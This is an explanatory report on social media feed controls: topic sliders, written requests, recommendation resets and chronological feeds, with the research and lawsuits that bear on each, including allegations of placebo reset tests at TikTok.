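These experiments are good evidence that a company can use some stated preferences without losing engagement, but weaker evidence that it would honour a preference that conflicts with engagement. The question about returning measures what people expect to do, which may differ from what they want. Someone trying to give up celebrity gossip who expects to come back for more could truthfully answer "very likely", and the ranking system might then show them more of it.

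## Topic lists, sliders and written instructions

When someone presses "show fewer posts", the ranking system has to infer what they objected to. Topic controls let users say what they want less of. A user can remove "football" from a list of interests, turn down a slider, or type "less football, more cooking". The platform still has to work out which posts the request covers and how much weight to give it relative to what the user watches.

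### From behaviour to topics to scores

These controls often start with the platform's guess about what interests the user. Instagram first fills the user's topic list from their activity in the app, and the user then edits it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Tapping a topic shows examples of the videos it covers, according to Social Media Today. The examples are useful because a label such as "fitness" could mean physiotherapy exercises, bodybuilding or weight-loss diaries, and the user may object to only one of these.

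The software then has to match topics to posts. In the expanded version of Pilot, the Bluesky prototype, a language model gives each post a few short topic tags. If the user's term matches a tag exactly, the rule applies. Otherwise, the software converts the term and the tags into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and applies the rule if the two are close enough. Goyal and colleagues set a stricter threshold for excluding posts than for including them, because users are unlikely to notice when a rule wrongly removes a post.

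The last step is to combine the request with predictions based on behaviour. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, give the full formula for a small political news recommender that they built for an experiment:

score = λ × predicted chance of an upvote + (1 − λ) × (topic match + stance match) ÷ 2

The designer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to behaviour. The topic match compares the reader's stated interests with the article's topics, and the stance match does the same for political positions. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

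Suppose a reader rates their interest in immigration at 4 and in taxes at 3. An article purely about immigration has a topic match of 4 ÷ √(4² + 3²) = 0.8, and one purely about taxes has 0.6. In this example, λ is 0.5 and both articles have a stance match of 0.6. If the reader then turns immigration down to zero, the immigration article's topic match falls to 0 and the tax article's rises to 1.

| Article | Predicted chance of an upvote | Score before | Score after |
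|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Taxes | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The immigration article still ranks first, even though the reader has set their interest in the subject to zero. The order would change only if λ were below about 0.45. A slider's lowest setting can therefore have very different effects on two platforms, depending on the value of λ, which users may never see.

### What current products accept

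Instagram began testing its Your Algorithm control on Reels in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Later that month, it was testing easier ways to find the topic list, including pulling down on the home screen. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, cautioned that "some might not work" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). Users can ask for subjects through the control, but not for more posts from accounts they follow.

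In October 2026, Facebook began accepting feed requests in ordinary language. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the feature covers both the main feed and Reels, and that Facebook says the system responds immediately. Facebook is also adding follow-up questions to its "interested" and "not interested" buttons so that people can explain what they liked or disliked. This could make a button press much less ambiguous. For example, someone who rejects a video of a man shouting about a football transfer could say that they dislike the shouting.

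The explanation helps only if the system can act on it. Meta has found that matching people's interests involves audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topics. A user can write that they dislike shouting, which a topic list can't express, but the software will lose that detail if it converts every sentence into topics.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, the equivalent control is called Dear Algo. According to Meta, Threads users can also build a separate custom feed around topics or people they choose. A custom feed doesn't change the main feed, so it suits someone who wants a place to read about astronomy better than someone who wants to stop seeing diet advice. TikTok's topic sliders change how often each broad subject appears.

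### Whether "less" means "none", and for how long

TikTok's sliders only change how often a subject appears, so they may not remove it entirely. Meta similarly says that people can use Your Algorithm and Dear Algo to name topics they want to see "more or less of", but it describes its word filter as hiding posts. Meta's political content control comes closer to removing a subject, because it lets people decide whether Meta recommends political posts to them at all. However, it covers one broad category that Meta defines, and it applies only to recommendations.

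The effect of removing a topic from a list of interests is less clear. The platform might stop promoting the topic, lower the scores of posts about it, or filter those posts out entirely. If it merely stops promoting football, a football video can still reach the feed because the user's friends liked it or because the system predicts that the user will watch it. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says that Instagram's prediction models help select the posts a person is most likely to engage with. Unless the platform filters the topic out, evidence of what holds the person's attention can therefore outweigh their request.

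The effect of a request can also wear off. When someone adds an interest on Facebook, Meta gives the topic extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). This is reasonable, because a new interest has little or no behaviour behind it. Posts about it would otherwise score poorly, and a temporary boost gives the user a chance to respond to some. But if the ranking then depends on behaviour, the control will work best for interests the user would have engaged with anyway. Someone who adds local politics out of a sense of duty and then scrolls past it may see fewer posts about it over time.

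An expiry date matters more for a topic that a user has removed than for one they have added. Someone who asked for no gambling posts finds out that the request has expired by seeing a gambling post. When a request for more gardening posts expires, the user misses some of those posts and can ask again. Facebook made the effect of "Show Less" on reels temporary in 2023, so users have some reason to check whether a removal lasts.

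Meta has called the Reels version of Your Algorithm "quite powerful", in a statement quoted by BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*. The independent audits of YouTube and TikTok don't show whether this is accurate, because they tested buttons on individual posts. Researchers could test it by adapting the cloning method from the TikTok audit. They would give several accounts the same history, remove a topic from the list on half of them, and compare the topic's share of each feed over several weeks. Some accounts should keep watching the topic and others should skip it, to show whether the effect of the removal depends on the user's later behaviour.

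### Seeing less AI-generated content

A request for less AI-generated content is harder to fulfil than a request about a topic, because it concerns how a post was made. A cooking video made with AI may have the same title, tags and recipe as one filmed in a kitchen. The platform can reduce only the posts it recognises as AI-generated, either because the poster disclosed it or because software detected it.

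Suppose 200 of the 1,000 posts in a feed are AI-generated and the platform recognises 120 of them. A slider that halves how often recognised posts appear would remove 60, leaving 140 among 940 posts and reducing the AI-generated share from 20% to about 15%. The strictest setting, which removes every recognised post, would still leave 80 among 880, or about 9%. If the software also wrongly flagged 5% of the 800 posts made by people, that setting would remove 40 of those too.

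The control could also make labels less reliable. If labelled posts reach fewer people, creators have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Labelled posts would then come mainly from honest creators and from those whose work is easiest to detect. The term is also vague, since it could cover an entirely synthetic video, a real photograph with an altered background, or a post someone wrote and then edited with a chatbot.

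Goyal and colleagues avoided some of these problems in Pilot by giving users information instead of a filter. Pilot estimates how machine-written an account's recent text appears and displays the result beside the account's posts, but doesn't use it to rank or remove anything. Participants found it useful. One used it to decide which posts to mark as "rarely show". Another wanted to filter by the score and to be able to dispute mistakes. Five of the ten participants preferred a numerical score to a yes-or-no label because it seemed less categorical. A score can still mislead, because people may read a 41 to mean that AI wrote 41% of the post.

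### Finding the right words

Pilot shows how different controls affect what people can ask for. Goyal and colleagues had ten people try three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes. The basic version had buttons on each post for seeing more or less. The middle version added keyword and author filters, written requests, and an editable list of stored preferences. The full version added topic matching by meaning, numerical weights, clickable topics inside posts, explanations, and a history of changes. All three used the same ranking method, and each participant started with the same sources in every version.

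When they had only the buttons, eight participants reacted to at least one post for a reason other than its topic. One couldn't read the language some posts were in and marked them as "rarely show", and Pilot inferred that the participant disliked art and design.

Written requests didn't necessarily solve this. A participant who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic", which few paper announcements would contain. Another participant's feed went empty when they excluded a dietary term by keyword, and the posts came back when they switched the same rule to topic matching. Clickable topics helped more. One participant found a post tagged with both Elon Musk and podcasts and could ask for more posts about one and fewer about the other.

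When all the controls were available, nine of the ten participants still used the buttons and only four wrote a request. Most used the broader controls to set a general direction for the feed and the buttons to correct it while reading. The table shows how many participants agreed with each of three statements from the survey.

| Statement | Basic version | Middle version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
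| Could predict what a change would do | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trusted Pilot's interpretation | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Found that the controls interfered with reading | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Trust was lowest for the middle version, which listed users' rules without showing how the rules had changed the feed. However, with ten people, a gap of two or three could easily be due to chance.

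The order of the sessions also mattered. Everyone tried the basic version first, then half tried the middle version second and half tried the full one. Three of the five who tried the middle version second preferred it, and four of the five who tried the full version second preferred that one. Since seven of the ten preferred whichever version they used second, it's hard to say which was better. The ratings also measure how the controls felt, not whether the feeds contained more of what people had asked for.

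In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues tested whether people write better instructions when someone asks them questions. They argue that an "articulation gap" holds back custom feeds, meaning that people want them but don't foresee the choices involved. For example, someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have considered how much sarcasm they would tolerate.

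In the experiment, 400 people first described a feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post useful or unwelcome. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions on their own. The software used each description to select and rank real Bluesky posts.

Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first feed, and 23% were neutral. People who revised alone were almost evenly split. Both groups had a second attempt and similar guidance, which suggests that the interview questions themselves helped. Interviewed participants also rated more of the new feed's posts as wanted and fewer as unwanted. The gain was largest for people whose first descriptions left out their more specific preferences.

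More than a quarter of the people who had the interview still preferred their first attempt. The feed followed the written description directly, whereas on Facebook or Instagram even a perfect description would have to compete with predictions based on behaviour.

### Getting an existing feed to follow instructions

Compass, the browser extension for YouTube Shorts, is designed to apply written preferences to a feed that the researchers don't control. A user enters a subject and chooses "see more" or "avoid". A language model expands the subject into a list of narrower categories, which the user can edit. When it is unclear whether a video matches, Compass prompts the user during viewing and updates the list.

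If fewer than 6% of videos over 48 hours match a "see more" preference, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube registers an interest. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before the user reaches them.

The comparison group had the same basic tools but had to start them by hand. Compass simulated viewing in the background once when someone in this group created a preference, and again only if they pressed a button, which they did less than twice on average in ten days. It ran these simulations an average of 21.5 times per person in the group with automatic support, compared with 5.9 times in the comparison group. This difference probably explains much of why the group with automatic support had more than twice the share of wanted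 content in its feeds. That group also spent 58.7% of its viewing time on wanted content, compared with 21.0% for the comparison group.

These measurements of the feed are stronger evidence than people's ratings of how much control they felt they had, which were also higher, at 5.28 compared with 4.19 in the comparison group. But the result doesn't show that YouTube follows instructions, because Compass imitated a user who watched and liked the right videos. It inserted 107 videos across the eight people in the group.

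Barua and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups for "avoid" preferences. Compass filtered out matching videos for both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the filtering worked.

Matching videos to a preference was less accurate with the expanded list of categories than with just the preference's name, but Barua and colleagues kept the list because people could read and correct it. On 408 video-preference pairs labelled by participants, the name alone scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while the list scored 0.68. Adding two example videos raised the name's score to 0.79 and the list's to 0.73.

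To keep up with scrolling, Compass also relied on limited information about each video, namely the title, description, tags and similar details, plus three still images. Some participants wanted to avoid AI-generated videos, but three stills might not show that a video was AI-generated. The study was small, its participants came from a university population, and the researchers assigned them to groups alternately instead of at random.

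### Whether more control narrows what people read

YouTube objected to filtering whole topics because people might choose only subjects that confirm their views. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that audited YouTube's buttons) tested this in their political news experiment with 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and political positions on 11 topics, and change those inferences with sliders.

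People with and without sliders both moved towards less politically diverse news. The two groups differed most among people who started with a moderately diverse selection, where those without sliders narrowed their reading more. People with sliders were more likely to move to less extreme articles if they began with strongly partisan ones, but somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes if they began with milder ones.

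Many participants moved towards news that was more centrist but less varied. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time, as it would if an even mix of far-left and far-right articles were replaced entirely with centrist ones.

The experiment gives little evidence that sliders narrow people's reading more than voting does, but it suggests that some people will use sliders to find more partisan news. Participants with sliders became more aware that their recommendations lacked diversity, but they could both see and change the system's inferences, so the experiment can't separate the effects of seeing them and controlling them. Participants chose among news articles from 2019 and 2020 and had a control for political stance, so a plain list of topics on a social network might have a different effect.

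Six of Pilot's ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, but none of the three versions let them ask for this directly. Adding keywords didn't help, because participants would have had to name things they hadn't yet discovered. One participant wanted the system to ignore their preferences in about a tenth of the feed.

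## Resetting recommendations or switching personalisation off

Some users may want a platform to ignore everything it has inferred about them. When a user resets their recommendations, the platform says it will clear what it has learned about their interests and start again. Switching personalisation off goes further, because the platform stops using predictions about the user to choose posts while the setting is off.

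### What a reset clears

TikTok introduced a reset called "refresh" in March 2023. TikTok managers Grover and Wang wrote that it would show people the For You feed "as if they just signed up", and that recommendations would then be based on their new activity. A refresh doesn't affect the accounts a user follows or settings such as word and hashtag filters.

Instagram began testing a similar control in November 2024. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024), the control clears recommendations in the main feed, Reels and the Explore page. It also lets users review the accounts they follow and unfollow any they no longer want. TechPP's *How to Reset Instagram Feed* (2025) adds that past likes, comments and follows stay in place, and that users can't undo a reset. So users also lose the recommendations they enjoyed.

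Neither company's announcement lists what information about a person the ranking system still has after a reset. This probably includes age, since TikTok keeps some mature videos out of teenagers' feeds and has no reason to stop after a refresh. Apps can also usually detect a user's country, language and type of phone. They can have all this information about new users too, so even a completely fresh feed may reflect age and location.

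It is also unclear whether earlier "not interested" presses still count after a refresh. If TikTok really treats someone as a new user, it will ignore months of these presses as well as the viewing that led to them. Someone who had nearly got rid of diet videos might then see more of them. Muted words don't carry this risk, because TikTok keeps them as settings.

Salvatore Romano, a researcher at the European nonprofit AI Forensics, told the Mozilla Foundation that a refresh deletes no data from TikTok's servers. Romano said TikTok recommends different topics for a while and later returns to the ones the person used to like, but didn't describe a test that showed this. If Romano is right, Netsafe goes too far in telling users that they can "completely reset" the feed.

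### Why old subjects return

A subject can return to the feed even if the platform has discarded all its data about the user, because the user's habits haven't changed. The system can learn from those habits even if the user never likes or follows anything. Romano says TikTok measures watch time to the millisecond and learns a lot from videos that people watch twice. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, 25 videos from a search were enough to begin establishing a strong interest on a test account.

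In an invented example, a newly reset feed shows 200 popular videos, 10 of which (5%) are about dieting. The user finishes 6 of the 10 diet videos (60%) and 38 of the other 190 (20%), so diet videos make up about 14% of those they finish.

Suppose the platform gives dieting that same 14% share of the next 200 videos, and repeats the process after each batch. The ratio of diet videos to other videos then triples each time, because 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

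| Videos since the reset | Share about dieting |
|---|---|
| 1–200 | 5% |
| 201–400 | 14% |
| 401–600 | 32% |
| 601–800 | 59% |

The example shows how a modest difference in viewing habits can rebuild a feed's focus on a topic within a few hundred videos. If the user finished diet videos no more often than other videos, their share of the feed would stay at 5%. Real ranking systems are more complicated, and TikTok says it limits repeated videos about extreme dieting.

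A reset works best for someone whose interests have already changed, such as a person who has finished planning a wedding. It works poorly for someone who still lingers over videos they would rather not see, unless they also skip or reject those videos from the start. Romano suggests searching for new topics and engaging with the results. Romano recommends opening a new account to start over completely, though the user would then have to rebuild their follows and filters.

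When an old subject returns after a reset, the user can't tell whether TikTok has gone back to stored data or learned the interest again. Researchers could test this by having a reset account and a new account both skip every video on the subject. If the subject returned only on the reset account, the old data would be the likely cause.

### New York's allegations about TikTok's reset

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that when some people asked TikTok to reset their recommendations, it gave them a version of the feature that did nothing. James sued TikTok in 2024 and added this claim in a sealed update to the complaint in August 2026. The allegations became public on 7 October, Novak Jones (2026) reported for Reuters in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

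The state alleges that TikTok ran these tests repeatedly in 2023 on thousands of users, including teenagers and children. These users had turned on a feature called "Algo Refresh" and believed it was working, but their feeds didn't change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who had the working version to learn how the reset affected time on the site and advertising revenue.

The state also says the working version made only a temporary change, although TikTok told users it would reset the recommendation algorithm. Romano had described something similar. Neither account specifies how long the change lasted.

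According to the lawsuit, a product manager who worked on digital well-being objected to the tests, writing in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court filings. In a statement, it said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to "validate the experience" and see how they work in practice. TikTok didn't say in the statement whether some users received a reset that did nothing. The case was still pending in October 2026, and the allegations had not been proven in court.

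A placebo group separates the effect of the reset from differences between people who ask for one and people who don't. Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons used a placebo group for scientific reasons too, but its participants had volunteered for research.

A company could instead offer the reset to a random group of users and compare all of them, whether or not they used it, with people who never had the option. This would deceive nobody, but it would need far more people. If 1% of users chose the reset and it cut their time on the app by 10%, the average for the whole group would fall by 0.1%. Detecting an effect 100 times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many people, so a test that needed thousands of users would now need tens of millions. The company could more simply tell people that their reset will begin in two weeks, and use the waiting period for the comparison.

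If the allegations are true, some people who saw no change had reset their recommendations correctly. They could not have known whether the reset had done nothing or had worn off.

### The safety change TikTok held back

New York's lawsuit also covers a separate test on people who hadn't asked for anything. In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation system to stop it from flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning less effective at keeping people on the app. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the test, drawing on a Bloomberg report about a confidential TikTok document.

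Companies routinely keep some users on an old version to measure the effect of a change. This case is more troubling because the change was a safety measure. The group without it included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos the teenager had seen in the two weeks before the death and found that almost 10% broke its rules. Another 73% were allowed under the rules but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles. The review doesn't establish whether the safer version would have prevented the death.

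James argues that the test, by design, made the app less safe for its participants. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave part of its traffic on "the original experience". It denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. Novak Jones says TikTok turned safety features off for randomly selected accounts, whereas the other two reports describe users who never received the change.

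### Feeds without personal predictions

Users who switch personalisation off avoid having the system relearn their habits. The posts they see then depend on the type of feed that replaces the personalised one.

| Feed | How it orders posts | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Newest first | Recommended posts | Everything that followed accounts post, on any subject |
| Unpersonalised | By popularity, locally or worldwide | Posts selected from the user's own history | Popular posts on any subject, including ones the user has rejected |

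Instagram's Following feed is chronological, and so are TikTok's Following and Friends feeds when personalisation is off. X also offers a chronological feed, but users have to check how the Following tab is sorted.

A chronological feed removes strangers' posts but gives a lot of space to people who post often. If someone follows 100 accounts, and 99 post once a day while the other posts 50 times, that account supplies a third of the feed. X's ranked feed reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, which a chronological feed does not do. Users can fix this by unfollowing or muting the account.

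TikTok offers an unpersonalised For You feed in Europe because of EU law. This feed shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, according to PhoneArena's *TikTok adapts to EU digital rules*. It still depends on what holds people's attention, but uses everyone's behaviour instead of one person's.

An unpersonalised feed should help someone whose history keeps bringing up a subject that most people ignore. In the TikTok audit, test accounts that skipped everything rarely received betting videos, so a person trying to stop gambling might see few of them. An unpersonalised feed is much less useful for avoiding a popular subject. During a World Cup, someone who is tired of football could see more of it than they would in a personalised feed.

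### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiment on chronological feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, spanning the US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics. Adults who accepted an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feed were randomly assigned to keep the ranked feed or switch to a chronological one.

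People with the chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They also liked, commented and reshared less. Some of the time went to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% (2.19 hours) and time on YouTube by 20% (5.63 hours) over the study. Those increases average about one and a half minutes a day on TikTok and four on YouTube.

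Facebook's chronological feed contained about 15% more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, but about half as much uncivil content. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while more came from moderate sources or ones with mixed audiences.

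Despite these changes, people with the chronological feed didn't become significantly less polarised in their views on issues or their feelings about the opposing party. Nor did their knowledge of the election or their political participation change significantly. Three months may have been too short to show an effect. Friends and other accounts in their feeds also had ranked feeds, which could have influenced what they shared.

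The finding about untrustworthy sources needs a further qualification because, for part of the experiment, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, including measures to make untrustworthy news less visible.

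Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. Using different Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period when the emergency changes may have been active. As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. Reversing a 24% fall would raise that to 59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78, so the ranked feed's advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%.

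This probably overcorrects, because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in election rumours could have hidden some of the changes' effect. Even after the correction, the chronological feed has more untrustworthy content, though the gap may have been much smaller in ordinary times.

Leaving the ranked feed may have different effects now than it did in 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). If the ranked feed now does less to demote falsehoods, users lose less protection by leaving it. Recommendations also take up much more of Facebook and Instagram than they did in 2020, so switching to followed accounts would probably make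 a bigger difference to what people see.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X, without the company's involvement, to test the effects of switching the ranked feed on or off. They randomly assigned active US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed. Of the 4,965 users in the final sample, 76% had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

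Some participants also installed a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts from each feed. The table shows the average shares.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

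Switching to the chronological feed on X was a poor way to avoid politics, because nearly half the posts in that feed were still political. It did replace some posts by activists with news. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more politics than the ranked one. The effect of switching therefore depends on what a platform's ranking promotes and which accounts a person follows, so results from one platform don't reliably apply to another.

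X's tendency to promote conservative content predates Musk's purchase of the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. The study found that ranking gave the mainstream right a bigger boost than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the ranked feed on affected people's political opinions, while turning it off did not. The table shows how much people who switched differed, in percentage points, from similar people who stayed on their original feed.

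| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Every change in the middle column was statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column was. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect, since about three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification, hostility between parties or well-being. The changes in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

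Switching to the chronological feed also affected use of X less than it affected use of Facebook and Instagram. A combined measure of engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but increased it in a third of the runs. Switching feeds may therefore not help someone spend less time on X.

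### Why switching off may not undo the effects

A plausible explanation for the one-way effect on opinions is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed, so they still see those accounts' posts after switching back to a chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether using a ranked feed changes what people see in their chronological feed. They examined the chronological feeds of people who had started on the chronological setting. Among those assigned to the ranked feed for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had never switched, an increase of 60%. Posts by conservative activists were up by 28%.

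Most X users had been on the ranked feed for some time when the experiment began. Turning it off stopped new recommendations but left the list of accounts they followed largely unchanged. This could also help explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on attitudes in 2020. An earlier experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation, perhaps because it also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

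The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers had lists of follows for only 2,387 participants, and feed data from after the experiment for only 599. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently to ranking than those who had kept the default. And opinions can outlast the posts that shaped them, so seven weeks might have been too short to reverse them even if people had unfollowed every account they found through the ranked feed.

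Still, anyone turning personalisation off has good reason to review their follows at the same time, as Instagram invites users to do during a reset. The experiment didn't include a group that did both, so it is unclear how much reviewing follows would add.

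## The work of using feed controls, and cognitive disability

A feed control only helps people who manage to use it. They have to know it exists, find it, predict what it will do, carry out the steps, see whether it worked and, often, do it all again. Researchers have studied each of these stages among ordinary users, many of whom get stuck. People with brain injuries, intellectual disabilities, ADHD, dementia or aphasia (difficulty using or understanding language, often after a stroke) probably get stuck more often, though there is much less direct evidence about them.

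### Knowing that a control exists

Most people in the UK say they have heard of the common feed controls. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) includes a survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, which the polling company Censuswide ran in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 77% knew about marking videos "not interested" or disliking them, 76% about unfollowing accounts, 57% about hiding posts with particular words, and 50% about resetting recommendations. Only 36% felt in control of what they saw, and 65% wanted more control.

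Cybersmile commissioned the survey and runs a campaign called "Stop the Forced Feed", so it had an interest in finding demand for more control. The survey also used a single answer for having heard of a method and having tried it, so it can't show how many people use each one. 72% knew of "clearing my cache" as a way to change their recommendations, but clearing a cache deletes temporary files from a phone or computer and would normally not affect the platform's records.

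Actual use seems to be much lower. *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, cites a survey in which 26% of people said they had ever used content controls. Almost half of social media users knew about the controls but had never used them. Of these, 66% didn't think they needed any, 26% said they didn't have time, 14% found them too complex and 10% couldn't find them. Better design would therefore reach only some of these people.

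People may also know less about the controls than they think. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) showed 75 people a list of 35 possible Facebook settings, 24 of them real, and asked which ones existed. The average person got 23 right, one fewer than they would have got by answering "yes" every time. On a measure that corrects for guessing, 51% did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

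### Finding it

In the summer of 2019, Hsu and colleagues also asked 36 people to find six settings on their own Facebook accounts. The tasks included prioritising a friend's posts, turning off birthday notifications and stopping ads based on profile information. All 35 people whose sessions the researchers could analyse looked for a setting in the wrong place at least once. Many looked for birthday notifications under "Events", for example. Most resorted to trial and error at some point, and some opened their web browser's menu, thinking it was part of Facebook.

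Facebook was introducing a new notifications page at the time, which allowed a rough comparison. People with the old page took an average of 34 seconds to turn off message sounds, and those with the new one took 73. The new page listed the sounds under "Browser", and many people looked in vain for a heading that mentioned sounds or messages. When the researchers later showed participants around the settings, all 13 who had the old page changed something on it, compared with about 20% of those who had the new page, which listed more settings. The gap is large, although Facebook had not assigned the pages at random for the study.

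Facebook's menus have changed since 2019, so the times are out of date. The underlying problem probably remains, because a company still has to put each setting under some heading, and users may expect a different one. Even a control attached to each post can be hard to find. Two TikTok users interviewed for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (Vera and Ghosh, 2025) said this about the "Not interested" button.

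### Predicting what it will do

People can also misunderstand a control once they find it. Ten participants in the Facebook study tried to delete their accounts permanently by choosing "deactivate", which is temporary. Eight thought that turning off personalised ads, or removing advertisers or ad interests, would reduce the number of ads.

Predicting the effect of a control on a ranked feed is even harder, because it requires some idea of how the ranking works. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) noted in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* that users were often unaware that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. As the title suggests, someone who doesn't know this may take a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that they aren't close.

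People now tend to know that software picks their posts, and they have their own explanations of how, which researchers call folk theories. Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they had tried to avoid. Some blamed a single search, and one said a search had shaped their feed for five weeks. Others blamed their friends' viewing, or a video that had kept replaying while they were distracted. Two thought they saw misogynistic videos because they disagreed with them, since people who criticise such videos often include the original clip.

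Some of these theories are plausible, and the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports the one about searches. But users can't test their theories properly, because they never see the feed they would have had if they had behaved differently.

The theories still influence which controls people use. Nine of the 14 TikTok users scrolled quickly past unwanted videos, while only two pressed "Not interested" and two filtered keywords. Those who scrolled reasoned that TikTok counts the time spent on each video. That is reasonable, but the audit found that pressing "Not interested" usually worked better than skipping.

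The button was more popular among the 34 users of Chinese apps whom Li and colleagues interviewed. Of these, 21 had pressed "Not interested" and 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts. One participant avoided the button because they believed that if many users rejected a post, it might not reach others who needed it. Both studies relied on volunteers, and Vera and Ghosh selected people who had struggled with unwanted videos, so neither study can show how common these habits are.

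### Prompts and defaults

Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, tested ways of getting people to use a content control on a mock social network called WeConnect. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which 3,500 UK adults signed up and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts, of which 12 contained hate, violence or misinformation under "All content types" and two did under "Reduced sensitive content". Afterwards, participants could keep or change their setting with one click.

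The table shows the results for each version of the sign-up page. The last row comes from a smaller follow-up with 700 other people.

| Sign-up page | Chose "Reduced sensitive content" | Kept their first choice after browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pre-selected | 24% | 87% |
| "All content types" pre-selected | 15% | 87% |
| Examples of sensitive content shown | 29% | 88% |
| Tutorial that people had to complete | 27% | 91% |
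| Tutorial that people could skip | 25% | 85% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" pre-selected | 42% | 85% |

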